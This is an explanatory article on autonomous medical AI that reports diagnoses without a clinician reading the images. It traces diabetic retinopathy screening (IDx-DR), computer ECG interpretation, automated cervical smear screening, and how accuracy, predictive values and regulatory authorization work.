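# Autonomous clinical AI that reports results without clinician review

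## What does it mean for software to report a result without a clinician?

Autonomous clinical AI is medical software whose result takes effect without a clinician interpreting the same image or tracing. Most medical AI instead helps a doctor who still reads it. The standard example of autonomous AI is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

A patient with diabetes comes to a primary care office for a routine visit. A medical assistant takes two photographs of each eye with a retinal camera, and a program on the office computer uploads them to a server. Software there checks the quality of the photographs, analyzes them for retinopathy and sends back a result during the same visit. IDx-DR, the first product of this type that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market, gives one of two results. According to ACP's *First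 AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a notice from the American College of Physicians, one is that the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and needs a referral to an eye specialist. "More than mild" means retinal damage, or swelling at the center of the retina, that is serious enough to need a specialist. The other result is negative, with advice to screen again in a year. The patient's doctor reads the text of the result and passes it on, but nobody interprets the photographs.

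### Marking, scoring and reporting

Software can help read an image without replacing the reader. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, describes three stages in the development of these tools. Computer-aided detection, sold since around the turn of the century, marks a region for the radiologist to look at without indicating how suspicious it is. Computer-aided diagnosis also gives a level of suspicion, or a category such as "mass" or "calcification". With either tool, a radiologist still reads the mammogram. Autonomous software reports the case in the radiologist's place. Vara has European certification for a product that does this, so it has a commercial reason to present the step as a milestone, but the American Medical Association (AMA) makes nearly the same distinction.

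The AMA maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that American clinicians use to bill for their services, and a billing code has to be clear about who did the work. When the AMA introduced its AI categories in 2021, the set had one code for an AI service. It has since accepted 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and in May 2026 the panel in charge rewrote the definitions because applicants could not tell where one category stopped and the next began. The current text, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, has three:

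- Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data. It derives no score or classification and draws no conclusion, and a physician has to interpret and report.
- Augmentative software derives a score, an index or a classification that contributes to the patient's care, but gives no independent interpretation.
- Autonomous software derives such values and also generates the interpretation, with no physician involved at the time.

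The previous edition, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gave an example of each: an electrocardiogram analysis that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction (assistive), an estimate of blood flow through the coronary arteries (augmentative), and automated retinal imaging (autonomous). The distinction between assistive and augmentative is still unclear, because a risk assessment sounds much like a derived score and the new text allows assistive software to use phrases such as "risk for". A clinician reads the image in both cases, though, and people often call both assistive.

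The AMA's definition of "autonomous" software allows a physician to be involved after the reading, and the AMA divides such software into three levels according to what happens next. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action, and a physician decides whether to follow it. At Level II the recommendation takes effect unless somebody stops it, and the software must allow a reasonable chance to do so, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III the software starts the treatment itself and continues until a physician intervenes. Retinal screening looks like Level I, since the software recommends a referral and the doctor makes it. But a primary care doctor who has not seen the photographs, and could not grade them, has little basis for rejecting a recommendation that the patient come back in a year.

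Acting without a human is therefore different from diagnosing without one. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), by FDA official Heather Agler, places both AI interpretation of electrocardiograms and automatic insulin delivery on a single spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose acts on the patient more autonomously than an eye test does, but it issues no diagnosis. A smartwatch alert about an irregular heartbeat is a borderline case, because it reaches the wearer without going through a clinician but prompts a medical check rather than establishing a diagnosis.

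### Two ways to remove the reader

In the primary care office, the software gives a yes-or-no result for one disease for every patient whose pictures are good enough. After a positive result, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and finds out whether the software was right. After a negative result, the patient goes home until the next round of photographs. If the pictures are too poor to analyze, the operator takes them again, widening the pupils with drops if necessary. A patient who still has no result should see an eye care provider because, according to the FDA's warnings for IDx-DR (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), an eye that is hard to photograph may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy. A system's imageability is the share of patients whose images are good enough for a result. When it is low, many patients still need a human examination.

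Autonomous rule-out, by contrast, is used where human readers already review the images. Many breast screening programs have each mammogram read twice, and according to Vara, around 97% are normal. Rule-out software issues a negative result on its own only for exams it classes as clearly normal. It passes all other exams, including any it cannot process, to a radiologist, whose opinion decides what happens to the patient.

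In all these designs, a person checks only the positive results. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, point out that under autonomous eye screening the retinal specialist never meets the patients who screen negative, potentially 85–90% of everyone screened. A false alarm causes the patient an unnecessary trip and some worry, and the specialist discovers the error on examination. A missed case produces the same report as a correct negative. It comes to light if the patient develops symptoms or a later screening catches the disease, and even then somebody has to go back to the old image to learn whether the disease was already visible. With assistive software, a radiologist also looks at the images the software left unmarked and might notice a missed case.

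In its summary for IDx-DR, as reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA identified false negatives as the principal risk. The agency reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat screening would probably find what the first one missed, and that some of the missed patients would have a regular eye examination in the meantime. That second safeguard is weakest for people who do not get eye examinations, the people screening in primary care is meant to reach.

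### Counting the errors

To measure how often software is wrong, a study needs a reference standard, which is an independent judgment of each patient's true condition. In the IDx-DR trial, three experienced readers at a specialist center provided it by grading more detailed images by majority vote, without knowing the software's output. Every accuracy figure depends on that judgment, so if the readers and the software both miss a case, the study counts it as a correct negative.

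Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease by the reference standard, and a test that is right 90% of the time in both groups. Of the 100 with the disease the test finds 90 and misses 10. Of the 900 without it, the test correctly clears 810 and raises 90 false alarms. Four measures come out of these numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
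- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 90 of 180, or 50%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of it: 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

So a test that is "90% accurate" by either of the first two measures is wrong about half the people it flags. The reason is that healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one, and a tenth of a large group is as many as nine-tenths of a small one. The effect grows as the disease gets rarer. In general,

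positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. With sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 90%, the results for 1,000 people are as follows.

| People with disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
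|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 216 | 24 | 76 | 684 | 74% | 96.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8% | 99.9% |

The top row is close to the IDx-DR trial, in which about 24% of participants had the disease, partly because the company had sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The trial's positive predictive value was 73% and its negative predictive value 96%. In a clinic with healthier patients, a larger share of referrals would be false alarms. Hanhart and colleagues give positive predictive values of 12 to 51% for eye screening at prevalences of 10 to 15%. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 50 to 61% at those prevalences, so low prevalence alone cannot explain the lowest values in their range. Those values imply that much more than 10% of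 healthy people were wrongly flagged, unless sensitivity was very poor.

Negative predictive value needs more care because it rises as the disease gets rarer, even if the software gets no better at detecting it. In the bottom row of the table, a program that cleared all 1,000 people without analyzing any images would have a negative predictive value of 99%. Similarly, if 97% of mammograms are normal, a program that called them all normal would be right 97% of the time. A high negative predictive value for an autonomous rule-out system therefore means little unless the reader also knows the prevalence and how many of the people with disease the software cleared.

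A clinic can calculate the positive predictive value from its ordinary records, but not sensitivity, specificity or negative predictive value. In the 1,000-person example, the clinic refers 180 people, and the specialists' letters eventually show that 90 of them had the disease, which gives a positive predictive value of 50%. The clinic does not learn how many of the other 820 had the disease. Calculating the other three measures requires a study that applies the reference standard to people with negative results, or at least to a sample of them.

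Sensitivity and specificity also depend partly on the manufacturer's choices. Software of this kind typically computes a score for each image, and the manufacturer sets the threshold, or operating point, at which "normal" becomes "refer". Setting it to flag more images catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Suppose that in the same 1,000 people this change raised sensitivity to 98% and lowered specificity to 50% (invented figures). The software would now miss 2 people and flag 548. In a primary care office that would be close to useless, since more than half the patients would have to see a specialist. In a radiology department it might be attractive, because radiologists would read 548 images instead of all 1,000. A rule-out system can therefore run at an operating point that would be impractical for a point-of-care test, and a reader can infer very little about one system's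 specificity from the other's.

### What authorization means

Manufacturers need permission to sell such software for diagnosis, which in the United States comes from the FDA. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes the three main routes. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo authorization is for a new type of low-to-moderate-risk device with no such predecessor, and it creates a category that later devices can cite. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. News reports tend to call all three "approval", but IDx-DR received De Novo authorization in 2018, and later eye-screening products have followed it with 510(k) clearances.

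The European counterpart to FDA authorization is the CE mark, which lets a manufacturer sell a device in the European Union. European rules sort devices into risk classes from I to III, and an independent organization called a notified body, rather than a government agency, generally assesses devices above the lowest class. Neither an FDA authorization nor a CE mark requires anyone to use a device. Vara, for example, does not expect any screening program to adopt its autonomous product immediately.

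Autonomous products are a very small share of the AI devices that regulators have authorized. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA's category for software that detects diabetic retinopathy contains eight authorizations from four manufacturers, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. The FDA cleared the newest, iPredict-DR, on July 2, 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The other seven fall within Alshahrani's period and would make up about 0.4% of the list. This is a rough minimum because other categories may also include autonomous software. The figure also counts authorizations rather than distinct products, and several of the authorizations are for new versions of the same product.

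A looser definition gives a very different share. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 devices that the FDA authorized between May 2021 and April 2023, and put 21% under "autonomous decision" and 27% under "autonomous information". The remaining 52% were assistive, meaning that users must confirm or approve the output. By this test, a device can count as autonomous even if a clinician reads the same image. For example, software can alert a stroke team to a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan without anyone's approval, while a radiologist still reads the scan.

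## What happened when computers first read electrocardiograms and smear tests?

Computer diagnosis is much older than the neural networks in today's medical AI. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. In 1960, Pipberger and colleagues reported the first attempt to interpret one by computer, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Clinical use began in the early 1970s. By 1992, when Kors wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, fairly cheap portable machines that interpreted an ECG almost instantly had replaced the bulky equipment of the 1960s. Automated interpretation is now a standard function of ECG machines.

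A computer's ECG interpretation still normally counts as a draft until a physician has reviewed and signed it, a step clinicians call an overread. Professional rules and payment both help keep the physician involved. According to *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023), the American Heart Association recommends that emergency departments record an ECG within 10 minutes of arrival for every patient with chest pain and that a clinician screen it immediately. American billing codes separate the recording of an ECG from its "interpretation and report", and physicians earn a fee for the second part.

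### Rules and networks

A traditional ECG program has two parts, Kors explains. The measurement part cleans up the signal, finds each wave and marks where it begins and ends, which gives heights, durations and intervals. The diagnostic part then applies criteria to those numbers, often as a decision tree. One textbook criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, is met when the depth of a wave from one side of the chest plus the height of a wave from the other is 3.5 millivolts or more.

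Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the small wave that normally comes before each beat disappears and the beats come at irregular intervals. A program can use such rules to check for both signs. But a tremor can hide the small wave in noise, and a few extra beats can make an otherwise normal rhythm irregular, so the program may report atrial fibrillation in someone who does not have it.

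Developers of a neural network supply tracings that experts have labeled instead of writing the criteria themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal values until its output matches the labels. The Polish company Medicalgorithmics pretrained the main components of its DeepRhythmAI network on about 1.7 million five-minute strips of ECG, then fine-tuned them on 60,549 shorter ones (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*). A network can use patterns that no textbook describes, but an engineer cannot trace its mistakes to a faulty rule.

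### What the signature added

In *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, Willems, Abreu-Lima and colleagues (1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs. The reference standard was a clinical diagnosis that did not depend on the ECG. 382 people were controls, and the others had hypertrophy, a heart attack or both. The median program classified 69.7% of the cases correctly, and the median cardiologist 76.3%.

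| Condition | Programs | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Heart attack, front wall | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack, lower wall | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. None of those programs is still available, according to *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, so the figures don't show how well current products perform. They do suggest that a specialist at the time could add about seven correct classifications per hundred tracings. Even the cardiologists missed more than a quarter of the lower-wall heart attacks.

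The person who signs an ECG report is often not a cardiologist. *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners* used data from a British screening trial to compare general practitioners (GPs) with ECG software. The GPs found 80% of atrial fibrillation cases and correctly cleared 92% of the people without it. The software was about as sensitive (83%) and much more specific (99%). Combining the two raised sensitivity to 92% but lowered specificity to 91%.

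Among 1,000 people, 70 of whom have atrial fibrillation (close to the proportion in the trial), these percentages mean that the software alone finds 58 cases and raises 9 false alarms. Adding the GP's reading increases those figures to 64 cases and 84 false alarms. The second reader therefore finds six more patients with a treatable stroke risk, but about 75 more healthy people need a further check. That trade-off might be acceptable if a cardiologist reviews the positives, but not if everyone who tests positive goes straight onto medication.

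Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, studied how doctors handled wrong computer readings in ordinary practice. They reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, on which the software had reported atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the physician who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake. Ninety patients had unnecessary further tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the heart rhythm and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Forty-three patients received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation because of the error.

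The overread therefore stopped about three-quarters of these false alarms, all of which would have gone through in a system with no physician. That is still a poor result for a safety check, since the physicians had the tracing and the correct answer was visible on it. In a later Swedish study of primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the software was wrong less often, but physicians left a larger share of its errors uncorrected. The software was wrong in 89 of 988 patients, physicians did not correct 36 of those errors, and 12 patients took anticoagulants they did not need. Both studies began with positive computer readings, so neither can show how often the software missed the disease or whether a physician noticed.

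Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) describes an experiment in which readers interpreted ECGs with and without suggested diagnoses. A single correct suggestion made them more accurate, and a single incorrect one made them substantially less accurate than with no suggestion. Their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Tsai and colleagues had already reported in 2003 that wrong computer readings lowered readers' accuracy. This tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong, called automation bias, also affects people who read other medical images. Because of it, nobody can work out the accuracy of a signed report by treating the computer and the physician as independent readers.

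### Does a "normal" ECG need a doctor?

Nurses and technicians record ECGs at triage, before a doctor has seen the patient, and somebody then interrupts a physician to look at each one. Emergency physicians have argued for years about whether a tracing that the software labels normal could wait until the patient's turn comes, which would be a narrow form of autonomous rule-out.

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected 855 triage ECGs over 16 weeks at the University of North Carolina. The software labeled 222 of them normal, and a cardiologist later disagreed with 13 of those labels. Two emergency physicians, who did not know the purpose of the study, then judged whether any of the 13 ECGs would have changed the patient's care at triage. One physician identified a single ECG that would have led them to give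 the patient a bed immediately. Hughes and colleagues calculated a negative predictive value of 99% and suggested that it might be safe to drop the physician's review of ECGs the software labeled normal.

Smith, the emergency physician behind a well-known ECG teaching blog, objected to this conclusion in *Just a few cases that the computer called “normal”*, pointing to the lower end of the confidence interval and asking whether readers would like to be 97% sure of not missing an emergency. This is a fair criticism of a study with 222 normal tracings, but larger studies have since largely addressed it. Deutsch and colleagues followed 2,275 patients in Massachusetts whose ECGs the same software had labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal". None had a final diagnosis of a heart attack or any other acute blockage in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. The lower confidence limit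 for ruling out the classic type of heart attack was 99.6%.

The Quebec study *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,051 ECGs that the computer had labeled normal and that physicians had also read on the spot. The physician's reading changed the patient's care in three cases. Two of those patients went urgently to the catheterization laboratory, where cardiologists open blocked arteries, and the third went to the resuscitation area. That is a very low rate by the standards of screening, but all three were the type of patient the 10-minute rule is meant to protect.

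The other objection is that these studies could have missed some heart attacks. The software and the guidelines focus on ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that raises one segment of the tracing. An artery can be completely blocked without this sign, and a cardiologist who reads the ECG days later may also call it normal. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog raises this objection to the Quebec study, which used the cardiologist's interpretation as its standard. Deutsch and colleagues used the discharge diagnosis instead, but they did not follow patients after the visit, and half of their patients were 47 or younger.

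The figure is less reassuring when the count starts from heart attacks instead of normal tracings. Relias Media's *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* describes a seven-year review by the emergency physician Jesse McLaren. Of 394 patients who had gone for emergency treatment and had a confirmed heart attack, 16 (4%) had a first ECG that the software labeled normal. Physicians recognized the problem at the time in over a third of those 16.

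The two sets of results are compatible. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 triage ECGs, the software labels 4,000 normal, roughly the proportion in Massachusetts, and 100 of the patients are having a heart attack (an invented figure). If 4 of those 100 have a normal label, the software misses 4% of heart attacks, but 3,996 of its 4,000 normal labels are correct, a negative predictive value of 99.9%. A physician who read all 4,000 immediately would catch one or two of the four, at the rate McLaren found. Whether that is worth 4,000 interruptions depends on what else the physician would be doing, and none of these studies measured the harm from interruptions.

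A better program might make more difference than a better rule about signatures. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) tested a neural network on 42 patients with a proven blocked artery, each of whom had at least one ECG that a rule-based program had labeled normal. The network identified the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of them (81%). Four of the tracings met the standard STEMI criteria, which a rule-based program should not miss. However, the cases came mostly from Smith's blog, and the study included only those in which Smith had recognized the heart attack on the tracing, so the network was tested only on heart attacks that an expert could already see. The study also included no healthy patients, so it could not measure false alarms. In an earlier validation study, the network found 66% of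 blocked arteries at a specificity of 97.7%, twice the 33% found using the STEMI criteria, but it still missed a third.

### Recordings that nobody sees in full

Some patients wear a heart recorder for days or weeks because their symptoms come and go. A technician reviews the recording with the help of software and selects episodes for a report, and the physician reads only the report. Johnson and colleagues asked whether DeepRhythmAI could replace the technician. The physician would still confirm the episodes the software selected, but no human would see the rest of the recording, which makes this a form of autonomous rule-out.

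They ran the network on recordings from 14,606 American patients. The recordings averaged 14 days in length, and 167 certified technicians had analyzed them between 2016 and 2019. An automated search then picked out short strips in which the network, the technician or both had reported an abnormal rhythm. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, annotated 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing who had reported what.

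For the most serious rhythms, such as long pauses and sustained runs of rapid beats from the lower chambers, the network's sensitivity was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The network missed a serious rhythm completely in 3.2 patients per 1,000, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. The gap widened with longer recordings, which is consistent with technicians getting tired. The network also raised more false alarms, about one for every 6 recordings, compared with one for every 14 for the technicians. It did worst on rapid rhythms from the lower chambers, where only 27% of its reports were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians'. Since a physician checks every reported episode, the false alarms take up physicians' time more than they endanger patients.

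The negative predictive values were 99.9% for the network and 99.1% for the technicians. Both are probably somewhat too high, because the study did not count rhythms that both missed. The technicians were working with an older, rule-based program, and a newer one might have helped them more. At least one author was affiliated with Medicalgorithmics, which makes the recorder and the network, although the study's steering group met without the company's employees. The network analyzed stored recordings, so no patient's treatment depended on its results.

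Even with these reservations, the result is strong evidence against the assumption that a human reading is safer. In this workflow, the physician always signed a report based on episodes that a technician had selected. The physician could reject a false episode in the report but could not find one that the technician had left out.

Newer uses of the ECG make a meaningful overread even harder. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, describes networks that screen for early heart muscle weakness or the risk of future atrial fibrillation, using patterns that human readers are poorly equipped to see. A physician can check a report of atrial fibrillation against the tracing, but the tracing offers little to check this type of prediction against, so the physician has to order another test or trust the software.

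### The machine that archived smear tests

On May 5, 1998, 20 years before IDx-DR, the FDA approved a machine that could report some cervical smear tests as negative without anyone looking at the slides. It was called the AutoPap Primary Screening System. In a smear test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytoscreener searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal ones. The work is slow and tiring, and most slides are normal.

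The FDA first approved AutoPap in September 1995, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. At that time it only rechecked slides that a human had already passed as negative. Its manufacturer, NeoPath, then applied to use it as the first reader. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary slide review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath submitted data from about 31,500 slides, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap had produced fewer false negatives and false positives than then-current practice in a trial of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories.

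The approval text, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed the machine to identify up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. The machine also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides from women they had designated as high-risk.

The system later became FocalPoint, a product of the medical technology company Becton Dickinson that combined autonomous rule-out with assisted reading. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes how it scans each slide and ranks it by the likelihood of abnormal cells. The laboratory can report the lowest-ranked slides as negative and archive them unread. For the others, a motorized microscope shows the cytoscreener ten places on the slide, and if any of them looks abnormal, the cytoscreener examines the whole slide.

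Several groups tested the archive category before the British trial. Bulgaresi and colleagues had staff quickly re-examine 24,503 slides that the machine had archived, and found 31 that looked abnormal or possibly abnormal. They estimated a negative predictive value of 99.99%, but only about half of the women they recalled for a repeat smear came back. Troni and colleagues instead waited for the next screening round. Among some 30,000 women who returned after a negative first result, precancerous disease was no more common after a machine-assisted reading than after a manual one. This design can reveal disease that both the machine and a human re-reader would miss on the original slide, but only in women who return.

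MAVARIC was a much larger test, with 72,837 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the slides to manual reading alone. Cytoscreeners read the other 48,271 twice, once manually and once with one of two automated systems, and the more abnormal result decided the woman's care. The researchers measured detection of CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

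Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading in relative terms, or 6.3 percentage points in absolute terms, although the cytoscreeners read 60–80% more slides a day. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the cytoscreener the abnormal cells, but the cytoscreener had failed to recognize them. The staff also found the work more monotonous.

FocalPoint's archive function put 22% of its slides in the "no further review" category, and those slides contained only 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+. Archiving the same number of slides at random would have missed about 22%. Since 1.5% of the women in the double-reading group had CIN2+, a loss of 3.1% means about one missed case for every 2,200 women screened. By the same calculation, assisted reading missed about one more case than manual reading for every 1,100 women. Restricting the archive to routine screening samples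 would have reduced the loss to under 1% of cases. These figures include only disease that at least one reading detected, because women with two negative readings had no further examination.

In this trial, assisted reading, which involved a human, missed more disease than the archive function, which did not. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing assisted reading but thought the archive function deserved further consideration, perhaps with a quick manual check of some slides for quality control. They calculated that the archive function would save money and be cost-effective unless a health service was willing to pay at least £2,500 for each additional case that full manual reading would find.

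Screening programs have since been replacing the smear as the first step with a laboratory test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Australia switched in 2017, as Oncology News' *Study questions added value of co-testing in cervical cancer screening* notes. Laboratories in such a program read far fewer smears, mainly from women who carry the virus, and disease is more common among these women. A machine that sets aside the obviously normal slides therefore saves less work and has a lower negative predictive value. FocalPoint's ranking might still help to choose which of these women need an examination. *Automated cervical screening and triage based on HPV testing* found that a score from the machine did this as well as human smear reading among 1,839 women with the virus in California.

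The FDA's database still lists its approval of AutoPap, now held by Becton Dickinson, with no withdrawal date. The rival PAPNET system, which the FDA approved in the same year, lost its approval in 2009. Newer products have a more modest role. Hologic's Genius system, for example, uses AI on digital images of slides, and the FDA reviewed it as software that assists a human reviewer. Britain is considering such tools for its HPV-based screening program, and in 2026 its national screening committee was still gathering evidence. That year the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, cited a survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts.

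## How was the first autonomous diagnosis, for diabetic eye disease, tested?

AutoPap could close a case as negative, but a person still made every diagnosis of disease. IDx-DR reports both positive and negative results on its own. Its developers call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine, which is fair if reporting a smear test as negative does not count as a diagnosis. The company, formerly IDx and now Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the product LumineticsCore.

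The FDA based its April 2018 decision mainly on one pivotal trial, the main study a manufacturer runs to support its application. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the software and the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

### From photographs to a referral

Each of the two photographs per eye covers 45 degrees of the retina. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision.

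One algorithm then checks the quality of the four photographs. It has separate detectors for focus, color balance, exposure and whether the picture shows the right part of the retina. Within seconds, the operator learns whether to retake the photographs and whether the problem is framing or image quality. In the trial, operators had three attempts. If those failed, they widened the participant's pupils with drops and had three more. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

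A second algorithm detects the types of damage that an eye doctor would look for, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the small blood vessels, and the earliest visible sign of the disease), hemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Each type has its own detector. Most detectors are convolutional neural networks, a design suited to images, and the developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. The microaneurysm detector uses an older technique based on a set of image features at several scales. Another machine-learning algorithm, trained separately, combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient, either referral or rescreening in 12 months, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reported.

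A developer could instead train one network on whole photographs labeled only with the final diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that separate detectors make the software less affected by small changes in the image. They also expect less racial bias, because a hemorrhage is a sign of the disease in patients of any ethnicity. The argument is plausible, but the trial did not compare the two designs. It found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, although with only 25 missed cases it could have detected only a large difference in sensitivity.

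### A second set of photographs

The trial ran from January to July 2017 at 10 primary care practices in the United States. It enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision. The practices' existing staff operated the system. They had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before, and they received one four-hour training session.

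After the software processed a participant's photographs, a professional photographer took a second set with a different camera, always through widened pupils. This set had four stereo pairs per eye, which show depth and cover more than twice the area the software analyzed. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section and measures its thickness. Everything went to a specialist reading center in Wisconsin that had graded images for many earlier trials of diabetic eye disease.

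The readers there used a standard severity scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). Levels 10 to 20 mean no retinopathy or a mild form, and level 35 or higher counts as more than mild. Swelling near the fovea, called diabetic macular edema, also counts as more than mild at any level. Each participant's grade came from the worse eye.

The software sent its diagnoses directly to an outside contractor, and the practices' staff never saw them, so no patient's care depended on the software. The trial could measure accuracy, but not whether people with a positive result would go to a specialist, or whether using the software would save anyone's sight.

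### What the software found and missed

Both the software and the reading center produced a result for 819 people.

| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software: rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% (173 of 198) and a specificity of 89.5% (556 of 621). The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that adjusted specificity for how the trial recruited participants. Imageability was 96.1%.

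The software exceeded the preset targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but weaker evidence that it is above 85%. The specificity result is more secure because the lower end of its interval, 88.3%, is still above the target.

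About one in 23 people with a negative result had the disease, mostly in a relatively early form. The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. The published counts imply that 24 of the 25 missed patients were at the bottom of the referable range and had no significant swelling that the readers could see in the photographs. The other patient did have such swelling. This pattern supports the FDA's view that a repeat screening would usually find a missed case in time.

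The OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 people, but the expert readers had recognized it in only 6 of them from the stereo photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, possibly because of other damage in the same eyes. When Abràmoff and colleagues added the scans to the reference standard, overall sensitivity fell slightly, to 85.9%. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 97.4% (37 of 38) to 92.2% (47 of 51). In ordinary use, the four people the software missed would have waited a year for their next screening.

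A small separate study checked whether the software gives the same result when a person is tested again. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, three operators with two cameras put 24 participants through the whole procedure ten times each. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. This consistency means that repeating the test the same afternoon would probably not correct a wrong result. Repeat screening therefore depends mostly on the disease becoming more visible during the year to catch cases missed earlier.

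### Could the design have flattered the result?

The trial needed at least 149 people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Partway through, investigators began to seek out people with high blood sugar. The protocol had provided for this step, and a statistician triggered it without seeing any results. Of the 319 participants recruited this way, 101 (about 32%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other participants. They accounted for just over half of the trial's 198 cases.

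Such enrichment can distort both sensitivity and specificity. Higher-risk people who do not need a referral may still have mild damage, which the software could misclassify as something worse. The statistical model corrected for this, which is why the published specificity is higher than the raw one. Enrichment can also inflate sensitivity by adding severe cases, which are easier to detect, and Abràmoff and colleagues did not correct for that. The effect was probably small, since sensitivity did not vary significantly with blood sugar.

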